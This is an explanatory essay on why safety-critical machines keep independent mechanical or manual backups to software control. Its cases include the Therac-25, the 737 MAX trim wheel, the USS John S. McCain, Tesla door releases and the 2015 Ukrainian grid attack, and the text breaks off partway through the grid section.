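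A later safety analysis called for more hardware. A consultant read the code that controlled beam sweeping and energy selection and found no path that led to an error, but could not be confident because the code was so complex. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks for both functions, and these would work without the computer. Leveson and Turner considered this suitably conservative, though they doubted the AECL report's description of other parts of the program as "straight-forward".

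### The same fault on the Therac-20

The best evidence for keeping the old hardware comes from a Therac-20 that a radiation therapy centre at the University of Chicago used to teach students. Its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, looked for a connection. He found that new students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The cause was the same error that had led to the overdoses at Tyler. AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25.

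The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its independent circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, although the machines differed in other ways and there is no evidence that the Therac-20 also had the counter fault. The circuits would block an unswept beam whatever the cause, so their designers only had to know that such a beam was dangerous, not that a fast typist could confuse the program. An independent safeguard like this can limit the harm from faults that nobody has found yet.

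The same circuits also hid the fault. The Chicago machine had been blowing fuses since it arrived, and nobody traced the problem to the software until patients had died on another model. If someone had done so earlier, AECL might have corrected the error before it reached the Therac-25. Lecture notes from NYU list the lack of follow-up on the fuses among the failings in the case. The Therac-20's clean record could also make its software look safe to reuse, although the hardware had been compensating for the software's errors. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 code.

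The psychologist James Reason made a general version of this objection in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He argued that layers of protection guard a system against most single failures but also make it opaque to the people who run it. Mistakes by designers, managers and maintenance staff can then lie dormant for years until they combine with some other event.

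Extra equipment can also cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson share Charles Perrow's concern about complexity and agree that redundancy encourages people to take risks, so they prefer to remove hazards or simplify the design. But they include interlocks among the measures that can make a system safer.

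The Therac-20's hardware safeguards did mask software errors, but that is a weak reason to remove them. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, and its faults were still hard to find. The editing fault was discovered ten months after the first overdose, and the counter fault nine months after that. The blown fuses in Chicago were a much better opportunity to find the error, because they occurred often and Borger could experiment without endangering anyone. However, the centre had no record of what the computer had been doing when each fuse blew. Leveson and Turner concluded that designers should build protection against software errors into both the software and the system around it. Logging every trip would address most of the masking problem, provided that staff read the log and treat repeated trips as a defect rather than a nuisance.

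### Leveson's reassessment after thirty years

*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that engineers in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and weapons were still replacing hardware backups and interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware that remained. Radiation therapy overdoses also continued, including some in which operators could not see or respond to error messages.

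Leveson also warned against treating the case as simply a matter of bad code. In nearly all software-related accidents, the program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong or left out some situation. The Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors. Checking a program against its specification more carefully will not reveal a mistake in the specification. A hardware limit can still catch the resulting failure, as long as its designers did not take the limit from the same flawed specification.

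Leveson criticised numerical risk estimates most harshly. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used such an estimate to argue that the accident could not happen. She contrasted this with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had not lost a SUBSAFE submarine in the 54 years since. But SUBSAFE changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much the ban on probabilities contributed. Leveson's wider claims about industry rest on long experience and not on a survey of systems.

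### An anaesthesia machine that still has a bag

Stopping the beam makes a radiotherapy machine safe, because the patient can come back another day. But when an anaesthesia machine fails, someone has to keep supplying oxygen and ventilating the lungs, because the patient may be unable to breathe unaided.

Many current anaesthesia machines mix gases and run the ventilator electronically, but they keep simpler backups for the essential functions. A mechanical flush valve sends oxygen straight from the supply into the breathing circuit, even with the power off. The anaesthetist can also switch from the ventilator to a bag and squeeze it by hand.

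Both methods share hoses and an oxygen supply with the machine, so the American Society of Anesthesiologists recommends a further backup that shares neither. The first item in its 2008 *Recommendations for Pre-Anesthesia Checkout Procedures* is a daily check of a separate oxygen cylinder and a self-inflating bag, which refills with air after each squeeze. The society wants a bag and the tool that opens the cylinder wherever patients receive anaesthesia.

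This fallback is feasible partly because one trained person can ventilate one patient, whereas a hospital working on paper during a computer outage has to cope with all its patients at once. The bag replaces only part of what the machine does. It delivers no anaesthetic gas, so the team has to keep the patient asleep with intravenous drugs.

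## Manual controls that work only through a computer

Many controls that look manual now work only by sending signals to a computer. When a driver presses the accelerator of a modern car, the pedal moves only a spring and a sensor, and a computer works out how much power the engine should deliver. By contrast, an anaesthetist who squeezes a bag pushes air into the patient directly.

A manual control has direct authority if the person's action moves the part being controlled or cuts the power to it. Otherwise, the control sends a request to a program, which may carry it out, change it, delay it or ignore it. This is often an improvement on direct authority, because software can correct a clumsy command or block a dangerous one, but the control stops working when the software fails.

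### Pedals, start buttons and steering wheels

In an older car, the accelerator pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle, a flap that lets air into the engine. When the driver releases the pedal, a spring closes the flap. In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far the flap should open, and a motor moves it. The computer can also use this motor for cruise control or to reduce power when the wheels spin. However, releasing the pedal closes the throttle only if the computer registers the change and acts on it. Carmakers fit more than one pedal sensor so that the computer can detect when their readings disagree.

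Keyless ignition changed the off switch in a similar way. Turning a metal key opened the ignition circuit and stopped the engine. A start button signals a computer, so designers had to choose what a press should do at motorway speed, where an accidental shutdown would be dangerous. Toyota required the driver to hold the button for about three seconds. This protects against accidental presses, but a frightened driver who jabs the button repeatedly gets no response.

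Only some steer-by-wire cars keep a mechanical path. The Infiniti Q50, which Nissan introduced in 2013, offered electronic steering with a backup clutch. In normal driving the clutch stays open, and motors turn the road wheels. If the electronics fail, the clutch closes and joins the steering wheel to the road wheels through a shaft. This protects the driver even from faults the designers did not foresee, but only if the clutch closes. In 2016, Nissan recalled some of these cars because a programming error could sometimes keep the clutch from working as intended.

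Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale since late 2023, has no such shaft. It relies on duplicate motors, sensors and power supplies to keep the steering working after a fault, much as fly-by-wire aircraft use redundancy in place of a mechanical backup. A defect in their shared software could still disable all the duplicates, leaving the driver with no other way to steer. The Q50's clutch protects against more kinds of failure, but it needs testing and the shaft takes up space.

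### The Toyota dispute

In August 2009, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer and three relatives died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus ES 350 accelerated out of control. Investigators concluded that a floor mat made for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. The electronics were probably working correctly, since the pedal was down and the computer responded to it.

The driver had several ways to override the accelerator pedal, but none was easy. The start button needed the long press, which a driver of a borrowed car might not know about. Shifting into neutral would have disconnected the engine from the wheels. The brakes were linked hydraulically to the wheels, but an engine at full throttle cannot replenish the vacuum that boosts braking force. In tests of the same model, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that stopping the car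 in that condition could take more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal, compared with about 30 normally.

Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 over trapped and sticking pedals and paid $48.8 million in civil penalties, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Finds No Electronic Flaws in Toyotas as Cause of Unintended Acceleration*. Many drivers suspected that the electronics were also at fault. The Associated Press reported in February 2011 that NHTSA and NASA engineers had found no electronic cause of unintended high-speed acceleration after a ten-month investigation requested by Congress. Toyota said the findings should "put to rest unsupported speculation" about its throttles.

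The government expressed more certainty in public than NASA's engineers did. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said there was no electronic cause, "Period", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA study, called an electronic malfunction unlikely but would not say it was impossible. NASA also wrote in its report that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*.

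Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the agency and NASA reached their conclusions. A National Academies panel later reviewed the work and judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing the investigation, but urged the agency to build up its expertise in electronics.

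The dispute reached an Oklahoma jury in October 2013, in *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped down a highway exit and hit an embankment, injuring her and killing a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could stop one task on the engine computer while the others kept running. That task calculated the throttle angle and ran many of the safeguards against a wrong angle, so its failure could leave the throttle open and disable those safeguards. A remaining check might not cut the power until the brake pedal changed position, so a driver already braking might have to release the pedal first.

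Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown this fault occurred in the car. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Barr had shown how such a failure could happen but had not shown that it caused the crash. His finding is compatible with NASA's failure to find a cause and with the possibility that trapped pedals and driver error led to most of the other complaints.

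Whatever the cause, a driver whose throttle stays open needs a dependable way to override it. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that NHTSA was considering rules to require brake override systems and standardize keyless ignition, even though it had found no electronic defect. With a brake override, the computer cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. This would help with a trapped pedal, as in the Lexus crash, but might not if the computer had failed in the way Barr described, because the override is also software. Hydraulic brakes and a switch that physically cuts the ignition circuit would not depend on software.

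### The Boeing 737 MAX

A mechanical control can also have too little effect on the machine it operates, as happened on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Software had repeatedly pushed its nose down, as it had on a Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier.

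The software, called MCAS, moves the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail whose angle, called the trim, sets whether the nose tends to rise or fall. To raise or lower the nose more quickly, pilots pull or push the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer. Pilots can also adjust the trim themselves, either with thumb switches that run an electric motor or by turning a large wheel beside their seats that moves the stabilizer through cables. The wheel works without the motor or software, but it takes about 15 turns to change the trim by one unit.

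The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) explains that Boeing added MCAS to make the column harder to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On each flight, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

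Boeing also had to weaken an existing override. On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the motor from trimming the nose down. Because MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling back, Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. The thumb switches could still stop or reverse MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to restore the trim completely.

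The times and trim settings below come from the final report and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower setting means more nose-down trim.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Trim afterwards, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading starts to go wrong and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, while the right reads about 15 | About 5.6 |
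| 05:40:00 | With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS trims the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims down again | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | The crew turns off power to the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
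| 05:41:46 | The captain asks about the trim; the first officer tries the wheel and reports that it is not working | Between 2.1 and 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | With the power back on, the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims down for about five seconds | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends | About 1 |

Setting either cut-out switch to "cutout" disconnected the motor, as Boeing had designed it to, and the third MCAS command had no effect. Doing so also disabled the pilots' thumb switches. Earlier 737s had separate cut-out switches for automatic and pilot-operated electric trim, so a crew could turn off the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches. On the MAX, pilots had to disconnect the motor to stop MCAS, which left them only the hand-turned wheel.

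By then, the stabilizer was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull the column with an average force of 94 pounds. Pulling it raised the elevators, and the resulting air load on the tail made the stabilizer harder to move. Easing the pull would have made the trim wheel easier to turn but let the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield.

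The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) describes a test of the trim wheel in a flight simulator in Addis Ababa. Investigators set the trim to 2.5 units, close to its position on flight 302. When one pilot could not turn the wheel, both tried together.

| Speed in knots | Trim needed for level flight | Turns needed to reach it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 6.8 | 64.5 | Barely moved; the pilots could not complete one turn |
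| 250 | 6.2 | 55.5 | Did not move |
| 300 | 5.3 | 42 | Did not move |

Flight 302 was going faster than any of these, at about 340 knots on the captain's display and more on the first officer's. At Boeing's test rig in Seattle, investigators measured the force needed to turn the wheel at 340 knots. It took 21 pounds with the aircraft in trim and 30 to 40 pounds with the trim off by 1.5 units. At that setting, nobody could turn it with one hand, but two were enough. On the flight, the trim was off by about 2.5 units, which the rig could not reproduce, and the crew would have needed about 40 turns against an even greater force. The investigators took the first officer's "not working" to mean that the wheel was too hard to move, not that it had broken.

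The faulty sensor also contributed to the high speed. It made the left-hand altitude reading too low, so the flight computer did not detect that the aircraft had reached the height for reducing thrust, and the engines stayed near take-off power. The wheel's cables were mechanically independent of the software, but the same sensor fault both triggered MCAS and helped create the conditions in which the wheel would not turn.

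The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back by hand to slow down and reduce the air loads. But the simulator results suggest that this alone would not have made the wheel usable, since it barely moved even at 220 knots. Their best chance was probably to restore the trim with the thumb switches before cutting power to the trim motor. They had 38 seconds to work this out between the first MCAS activation and the cutout, while a stall warning shook the captain's column and an automated voice warned them not to sink.

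The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) disputed parts of the Ethiopian report. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and criticized the report for omitting this evidence. It also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. Ethiopian Airlines had added Boeing's bulletin to its manual, but the bulletin could not make the wheel easier to turn. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots able to counter it with the column.

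### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, sailors aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which touchscreen was steering the ship, and the ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

Several stations on the bridge could control the ship. At first, one sailor at the helm handled both steering and thrust. The commanding officer saw that this was difficult and ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring lee helm, to take over the thrust. While making the change on the touchscreens, a sailor accidentally moved the steering to the lee helm as well.

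The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that steering was actually available throughout. PassageMaker lists the board's finding that the system's electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts were not a factor in the accident.

The system was in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers, although its name suggests a safer fallback. Professional Mariner reports that this mode allowed a "unilateral transfer of steering control", so someone at one station could take over without the consent of anyone at the other.

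The crew then tried to slow down, but the controls for the two propellers were not linked. The lee helm reduced thrust only on the port side, which turned the ship further to port. Sailors in after steering, a compartment near the stern with local steering controls, also briefly turned the rudder to port. That backup worked, but the people using it did not clearly understand what the ship was doing. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported the problem.

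The NTSB placed most of the blame on the Navy, whose weak oversight led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The crew did not know the steering system well, and several on watch were severely fatigued, according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*. But the board also concluded that the touchscreen design made the errors more likely. It explained, in passages quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, that operators can miss important feedback when they can't feel or see a mechanical control move. With a pair of levers, operators can see at a glance whether both engines have the same setting.

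In 2019 the Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, starting in 2020. Sailors had said in a Navy survey that they preferred physical throttles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. Physical throttles would have made the mismatched thrust easier to notice, but would not by themselves have prevented the accidental transfer of steering. If a physical throttle sends its commands through the same computers as a touchscreen, it improves feedback but does not give the crew an independent way to control the engines.

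### Physical controls that show what the machine is doing

Carmakers have also moved many controls onto touchscreens. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now requires physical controls for some functions if a car is to earn its top rating, including the indicators, hazard lights, windscreen wipers, horn and emergency call. The scheme is voluntary, but carmakers value a five-star rating. The rule is meant to let drivers find important controls without taking their eyes off the road. It does not require an independent circuit, so a wiper stalk that signals a computer can still qualify.

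*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes "physically stateful interfaces", controls that also move to reflect what the automation is doing. When software turns off a light, for example, the wall switch flips too, so its position always matches the light. The motorized sliders on sound-mixing desks already work like this. Such a control could have shown the McCain's helmsman that the steering had moved to another station.

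The proposal also includes buttons that rise to suggest an action, and others that resist a press or retract when an action would be unsafe. In one example, the button that connects a generator to the grid gets easier to press as the generator synchronizes with the grid. The idea is still a design concept with early prototypes, including a push-button that can release itself and resist a finger. Goedicke and colleagues say they need a sturdier, reproducible design before they can tell whether such controls work well.

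Buttons that resist or retract could make the problem of authority worse. If a faulty sensor leads the software to treat an emergency stop as unsafe, the software may lock or retract the button. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that users could sometimes push through the resistance with extra force, and want designers to decide in advance when people and automation can override each other. The safest design for an emergency control probably lets software draw attention to it but never block it.

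The 737's trim wheel already shows the state of the system in this way, because it spins whenever the electric motor moves the stabilizer. The cockpit recorder on flight 302 picked up the sound of the wheel turning about a minute before the first officer tried to turn it by hand.

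## Electric car doors and emergency releases people cannot find

People in a car with electric doors may have a mechanical release that would open the door but not know it exists or be unable to find it. The crew of flight 302, by contrast, knew where the trim wheel was but could not turn it. Most of the evidence concerns Tesla, which pioneered these doors, but Michigan Public's *China bans hidden car door handles, a design popularized by Tesla* (2026) lists Audi, BMW, Ford, Lexus and Volvo among the other makers with electronic handles on some models.

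### How an electric latch works and why it fails

A car door stays shut because a latch in the door grips a metal loop on the body. In an ordinary door, pulling the handle moves a rod or cable that opens the latch. In an electric door, the handle or button only sends a signal. A computer checks whether the door may open and, if so, a small motor releases the latch.

The latch motor runs on the car's low-voltage supply, typically a 12-volt battery that also powers the lights and screens. The larger battery that drives the wheels normally keeps it charged. A crash can destroy the small battery or its cables, and electric cars generally disconnect the large one after a serious collision to protect people from shocks. The small battery can also go flat with age. Without power, the latch stays closed. This prevents a blown fuse from opening the doors on a motorway, but it can also trap people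 in a burning car.

What people can do next depends on the car model and where they are. The details below come from Michigan Public and from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) and *ODI Resume* (2026), two summaries by the US road safety agency's defects office.

| Position | Car | How to open the door when the car has no power |
|---|---|---|
| Front seat | 2022 Model 3 | Pull up a lever in front of the window switches |
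| Rear seat | 2022 Model 3 | No mechanical release on the rear doors |
| Rear seat | Some Teslas | Remove a speaker cover and pull a cable |
| Outside | 2021 Model Y | No mechanical release; connect another 12-volt source to two points on the car |

The outside procedure only restores power to the same electric locks, so it is not an independent way to open the doors. It also requires a portable battery, which a parent in a car park may not have.

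In 2023, Kevin Clouse of Georgia had a head-on collision in his 2022 Tesla Model 3, which lost power and caught fire. *Tesla faces NHTSA probe over Model 3 emergency door handles* (Hull, 2025) quotes his complaint that the front release lever had no visible label and that nobody had explained it when Tesla delivered the car. Clouse climbed into the back and escaped by breaking a rear window with both legs. According to NHTSA's description of the 2022 model, only the front doors had a mechanical release.

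The owner's manual shows the lever but tells drivers to use it only when the car has no power or when otherwise necessary, so a driver who follows the manual may never practise using it. Passengers have probably not read the manual.

### What the deaths and complaints show

Hull reports that Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents over about a decade in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. The count does not show how many of the 15 people would have lived if the doors had been easier to open, since a violent crash can bend the frame and jam any door, and can leave people unconscious or too badly hurt to move.

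The case against the doors is stronger where people survived the impact. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026) reports that in several of the incidents, occupants survived the crash but then died or were seriously injured in the fire. Even in those cases, investigators would need to examine the latch and establish whether anyone tried to open the door. Some of that evidence may emerge in court. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probes Tesla Model 3 Emergency Door Release* (2025) describes lawsuits over a Model S crash in Wisconsin that killed all five occupants and a Cybertruck crash near San Francisco that killed two college students. Both suits allege that the door design trapped the victims.

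Bloomberg's count also cannot show whether Teslas are worse than other cars. That would require similar counts for other makes and the number of crashes and fires that people escaped. The true number of deaths could be higher than 15, since it may be unclear whether the victims of a fire tried the doors.

NHTSA's inquiry into the 2021 Model Y gives better evidence of cause but much less evidence of harm. The agency opened it in September 2025 after nine owners complained that they could not open their doors from outside. Most often, a parent had got out to fetch a child from the back seat or had just put one there before a drive. Four owners broke a window to get in. None of the complaints involved an injury or a crash, so a bent frame could not explain the stuck doors. The available repair invoices list a new low-voltage battery, and no owner reported a low-battery warning before the doors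 stuck.

Nine complaints among about 174,000 cars is roughly one per 19,000. By late October the number of complaints had risen to 16, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025). These figures are not failure rates, because many owners never complain to the agency and publicity about an investigation encourages others to do so.

The total also depends heavily on which complaints are counted. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Investigation Over Door Handles* (2025) reports more than 140 complaints about stuck or malfunctioning Tesla doors since 2018, across several models. When NHTSA searched only for complaints about hidden or unlabelled mechanical releases in the 2022 Model 3, it found one, about Clouse's own car. To file such a complaint, a person would have to survive, learn that the release existed and blame its location or lack of a label, so a low count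 is weak evidence that people can find the lever.

### China's standard for both sides of the door

China was the first country to require car doors that people can open mechanically from both inside and outside, Michigan Public reports. In 2025, a driver died in a Xiaomi car whose doors would not open after a crash. The government published the standard, GB 48001-2026, in January 2026. It covers passenger cars and light goods vehicles.

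Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release outside and at least one inside. Li (2026), in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*, explains that the releases should work after a power failure, a severe collision or thermal runaway, in which a battery overheats uncontrollably. Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026) gives the main technical requirements:

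- **Outside:** On a car with electric latches, the mechanical handle must still open the door without tools after the prescribed tests. The handle must withstand a force of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kg, without breaking or coming off. The standard also specifies where the handle goes and how much room there must be for a hand.
- **Inside:** The mechanical handle must work independently and be in plain view, with nothing in the way. It needs a permanent marking of at least 10 by 7 mm and instructions in text at least 6 mm high. It must withstand 200 newtons, while an electronic button has to withstand only 50.

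The required marking is about the size of a fingernail, so in smoke or darkness the handle's position will probably matter more than its symbol.

Carmakers have up to three years to comply. New models submitted for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet every requirement except the one for hand space, which takes effect a year later. Models already approved must comply fully by 1 January 2029.

The standard still allows electric latches, although news reports often call it a ban on hidden handles. A carmaker can keep the button and motor if it adds the mechanical releases.

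China's regulator has also acted on cars already on the road, announcing recalls by nine carmakers in August 2026 that covered more than 4.27 million vehicles. Tesla accounted for about 2.98 million of them, according to ABC News' *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles in China over door handle safety risks* (2026). Global Times' *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk* (2026) reports that the regulator objected to the emergency handles inside the Teslas because they were too close in colour to the surrounding trim. A Tesla representative told the newspaper that the remedy would mainly be warning labels and software updates.

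Labels are a cheap way to help people sitting beside a release, but they do not give rescuers a handle. Software can help only while the car has power, for instance by unlocking the doors immediately after a crash. The recalled cars will therefore still fall short of what China requires of new models.

### The slower American route

The US standard for door latches, FMVSS 206, is meant to keep doors shut in a crash so that occupants are not thrown out. It does not specify where carmakers should put an emergency release or how they should label it. Clouse petitioned NHTSA in November 2025 to investigate the 2022 Model 3 for a safety defect, arguing that its emergency release lever was too hard to find and violated this standard.

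NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026. It cited the single matching complaint and the lack of any rule on labels or location, but accepted that a concealed release could trap people and lead to severe injury or death. At the same time, it granted another petition asking for a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all new vehicles.

Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* criticises the denial as a technicality. NHTSA had a reasonable argument for a general rule, since many makers use electric latches. But a defect investigation could have led to a recall of current owners' cars, whereas a new rule would normally apply only to future cars.

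A federal rule on emergency door releases is not certain. Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* quotes an NHTSA spokesperson as saying that granting the petition for one only begins the process of gathering evidence. The petitioner wanted all cars sold from January 2030 to have mechanical releases that are "intuitively obvious" and work after a complete electrical failure. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, thought that date was unlikely and noted that other vehicle safety rules had taken up to 15 years.

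In May 2026, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce advanced a bill that would make NHTSA require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches. By late July, neither chamber had passed it. A broader bill, which Representative Robin Kelly introduced in January, would also require a way for rescuers to get into a car that has lost power.

The Model Y inquiry was still open in July, according to Electrek. NHTSA limited it to opening doors from outside because, in its view, only people outside lacked a manual way to open them. The agency asked Tesla for any studies of how people use the doors, an analysis of what happens when the power fails, and the company's plan for removing trapped occupants. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25010-01* (2025) gave Tesla until February 2026 to respond.

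### Whether a visible lever would be enough

Carmakers adopted flush electric handles because they reduce air resistance and look modern, Michigan Public reports. Electric latches also have practical uses. On doors without window frames, the computer can lower the glass slightly before the door opens, which protects the seal. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted on electric doors for the Model 3 after others raised safety concerns during its development, according to Hull. The design was to include manual releases in case the power failed.

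None of these reasons justifies a hidden release inside the car. An interior lever adds no air resistance, and a cable can open the latch when the motor has no power. Using the lever might damage the window seal, but escaping a fire matters far more. A clearly marked lever at every seat would fix much of the problem for conscious adults while keeping the electric latch, and it might well have helped Clouse.

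People in a panic tend to repeat what they usually do, and someone who has opened a door with a button a thousand times may keep pressing it. A better design would use the same handle for normal and emergency opening. A light pull could trigger the motor, and a harder pull could move a cable. Tesla told Bloomberg in September 2025 that it was working on new handles, and Electrek describes the plan as combining the electronic and manual releases in one motion. By July 2026, Tesla was also shipping a mechanical fix on cars in China, according to Electrek.

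Rear doors are harder to design because if an adult can easily find the release lever, a child might pull it on the motorway. Ordinary cars have a child lock, which disables the inside handle but leaves the outside one working. An electric door can work the same way only if its outside handle also works without power.

The parents in the Model Y complaints needed that outside handle because a small child strapped into a seat can't use even a well-marked lever. Rescuers need it when the occupants are unconscious. But a handle that opens a locked car when the battery is flat would also let in a thief. A conventional key lock would let the parent in, but rescuers have no key, so the car also has to unlock its doors in a crash before the power fails.

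## Power grids: restoring service by hand after a cyberattack

A car's electric doors usually fail by accident, such as when the battery dies or the car crashes. Power companies also have to plan for attackers, who may study a control system for months before deciding what to disable. In December 2015, attackers remotely cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand. Ten years later, attackers wrecked the remote-control equipment at Polish wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

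### How people open and close a breaker

A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current on a power line. Opening it cuts power to the line, and closing it restores power. Breakers are in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Many substations have no permanent staff.

To operate a breaker remotely, a dispatcher in a control centre clicks its symbol on a screen. A SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) sends the command to the substation, often through a converter that connects a modern network to older equipment. A controller at the substation, the remote terminal unit (RTU), sends current through a coil in the breaker. The coil typically releases a spring, which moves the contacts. Protective relays can also open the breaker automatically when they detect a fault on the line.

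A worker at the substation can usually operate a remotely controlled breaker with a button or handle on its cabinet. Many cabinets also have a selector switch marked "local" and "remote". If the "local" position disconnects the remote circuit, nobody on the network can reverse what the worker does. The wiring determines how independent the local control is. A mechanical release on the breaker's spring works without electricity, but a button that acts through a digital relay stops working if an attacker erases the relay's software.

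### Independence from an attacker

An attacker with access to two control paths can disable both, even if they would almost never fail together by chance. The beta-factor model treats failures as random, so it cannot estimate that risk. The risk depends on whether the access used to disable the main path also reaches the backup, and on how much more work it would take to disable the backup.

Two controllers from different makers are unlikely to break down in the same week, but if both accept the same password, one stolen password can disable both. Mechanical switches are much harder to attack because someone has to go to each substation. Attackers can also choose when to strike, such as during a snowstorm that slows down repair crews. Some target the safety controllers that serve as the last line of defence, as in the TRITON malware attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant.

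After the attack in Ukraine, the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems (ICS-CERT) advised companies to make plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is not just broken but "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process" (*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016).

### Ukraine, December 2015

The attackers probably entered the power companies' office networks in spring 2015 through emails with infected attachments. They stole passwords and learned to use each company's control software. They then reached the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, which required only a username and password. The most detailed early account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity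 industry's information-sharing centre. It estimates that the attackers had been inside the networks for more than six months.

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, the attackers began opening breakers from the dispatchers' own computers. Within half an hour, they had struck three regional companies. The dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped working, so they could only watch the cursor move. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff at one company disabled an administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with another. One company cut off remote access in time to save only one substation.

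The companies lost more than 130 megawatts of load. ICS-CERT counted over 50 affected substations, while SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 and thought the true number was probably higher.

Opening the breakers caused the outage, and the attackers also disabled equipment that the companies needed for recovery:

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Control-system computers | Erased files and start-up data, and changed passwords | Dispatchers lost their view of the grid and their means of controlling it |
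| Communication converters at substations | Corrupted the built-in software | Remote commands could not get through, even from a repaired control centre |
| Backup power supplies | Scheduled them to switch off | Some data centres lost power, and restarting computers completed the damage from the erased files |
| Telephones | Flooded call centres with fake calls and, at one company, cut off internal lines | Staff had trouble learning where the power was out and reaching the substations |

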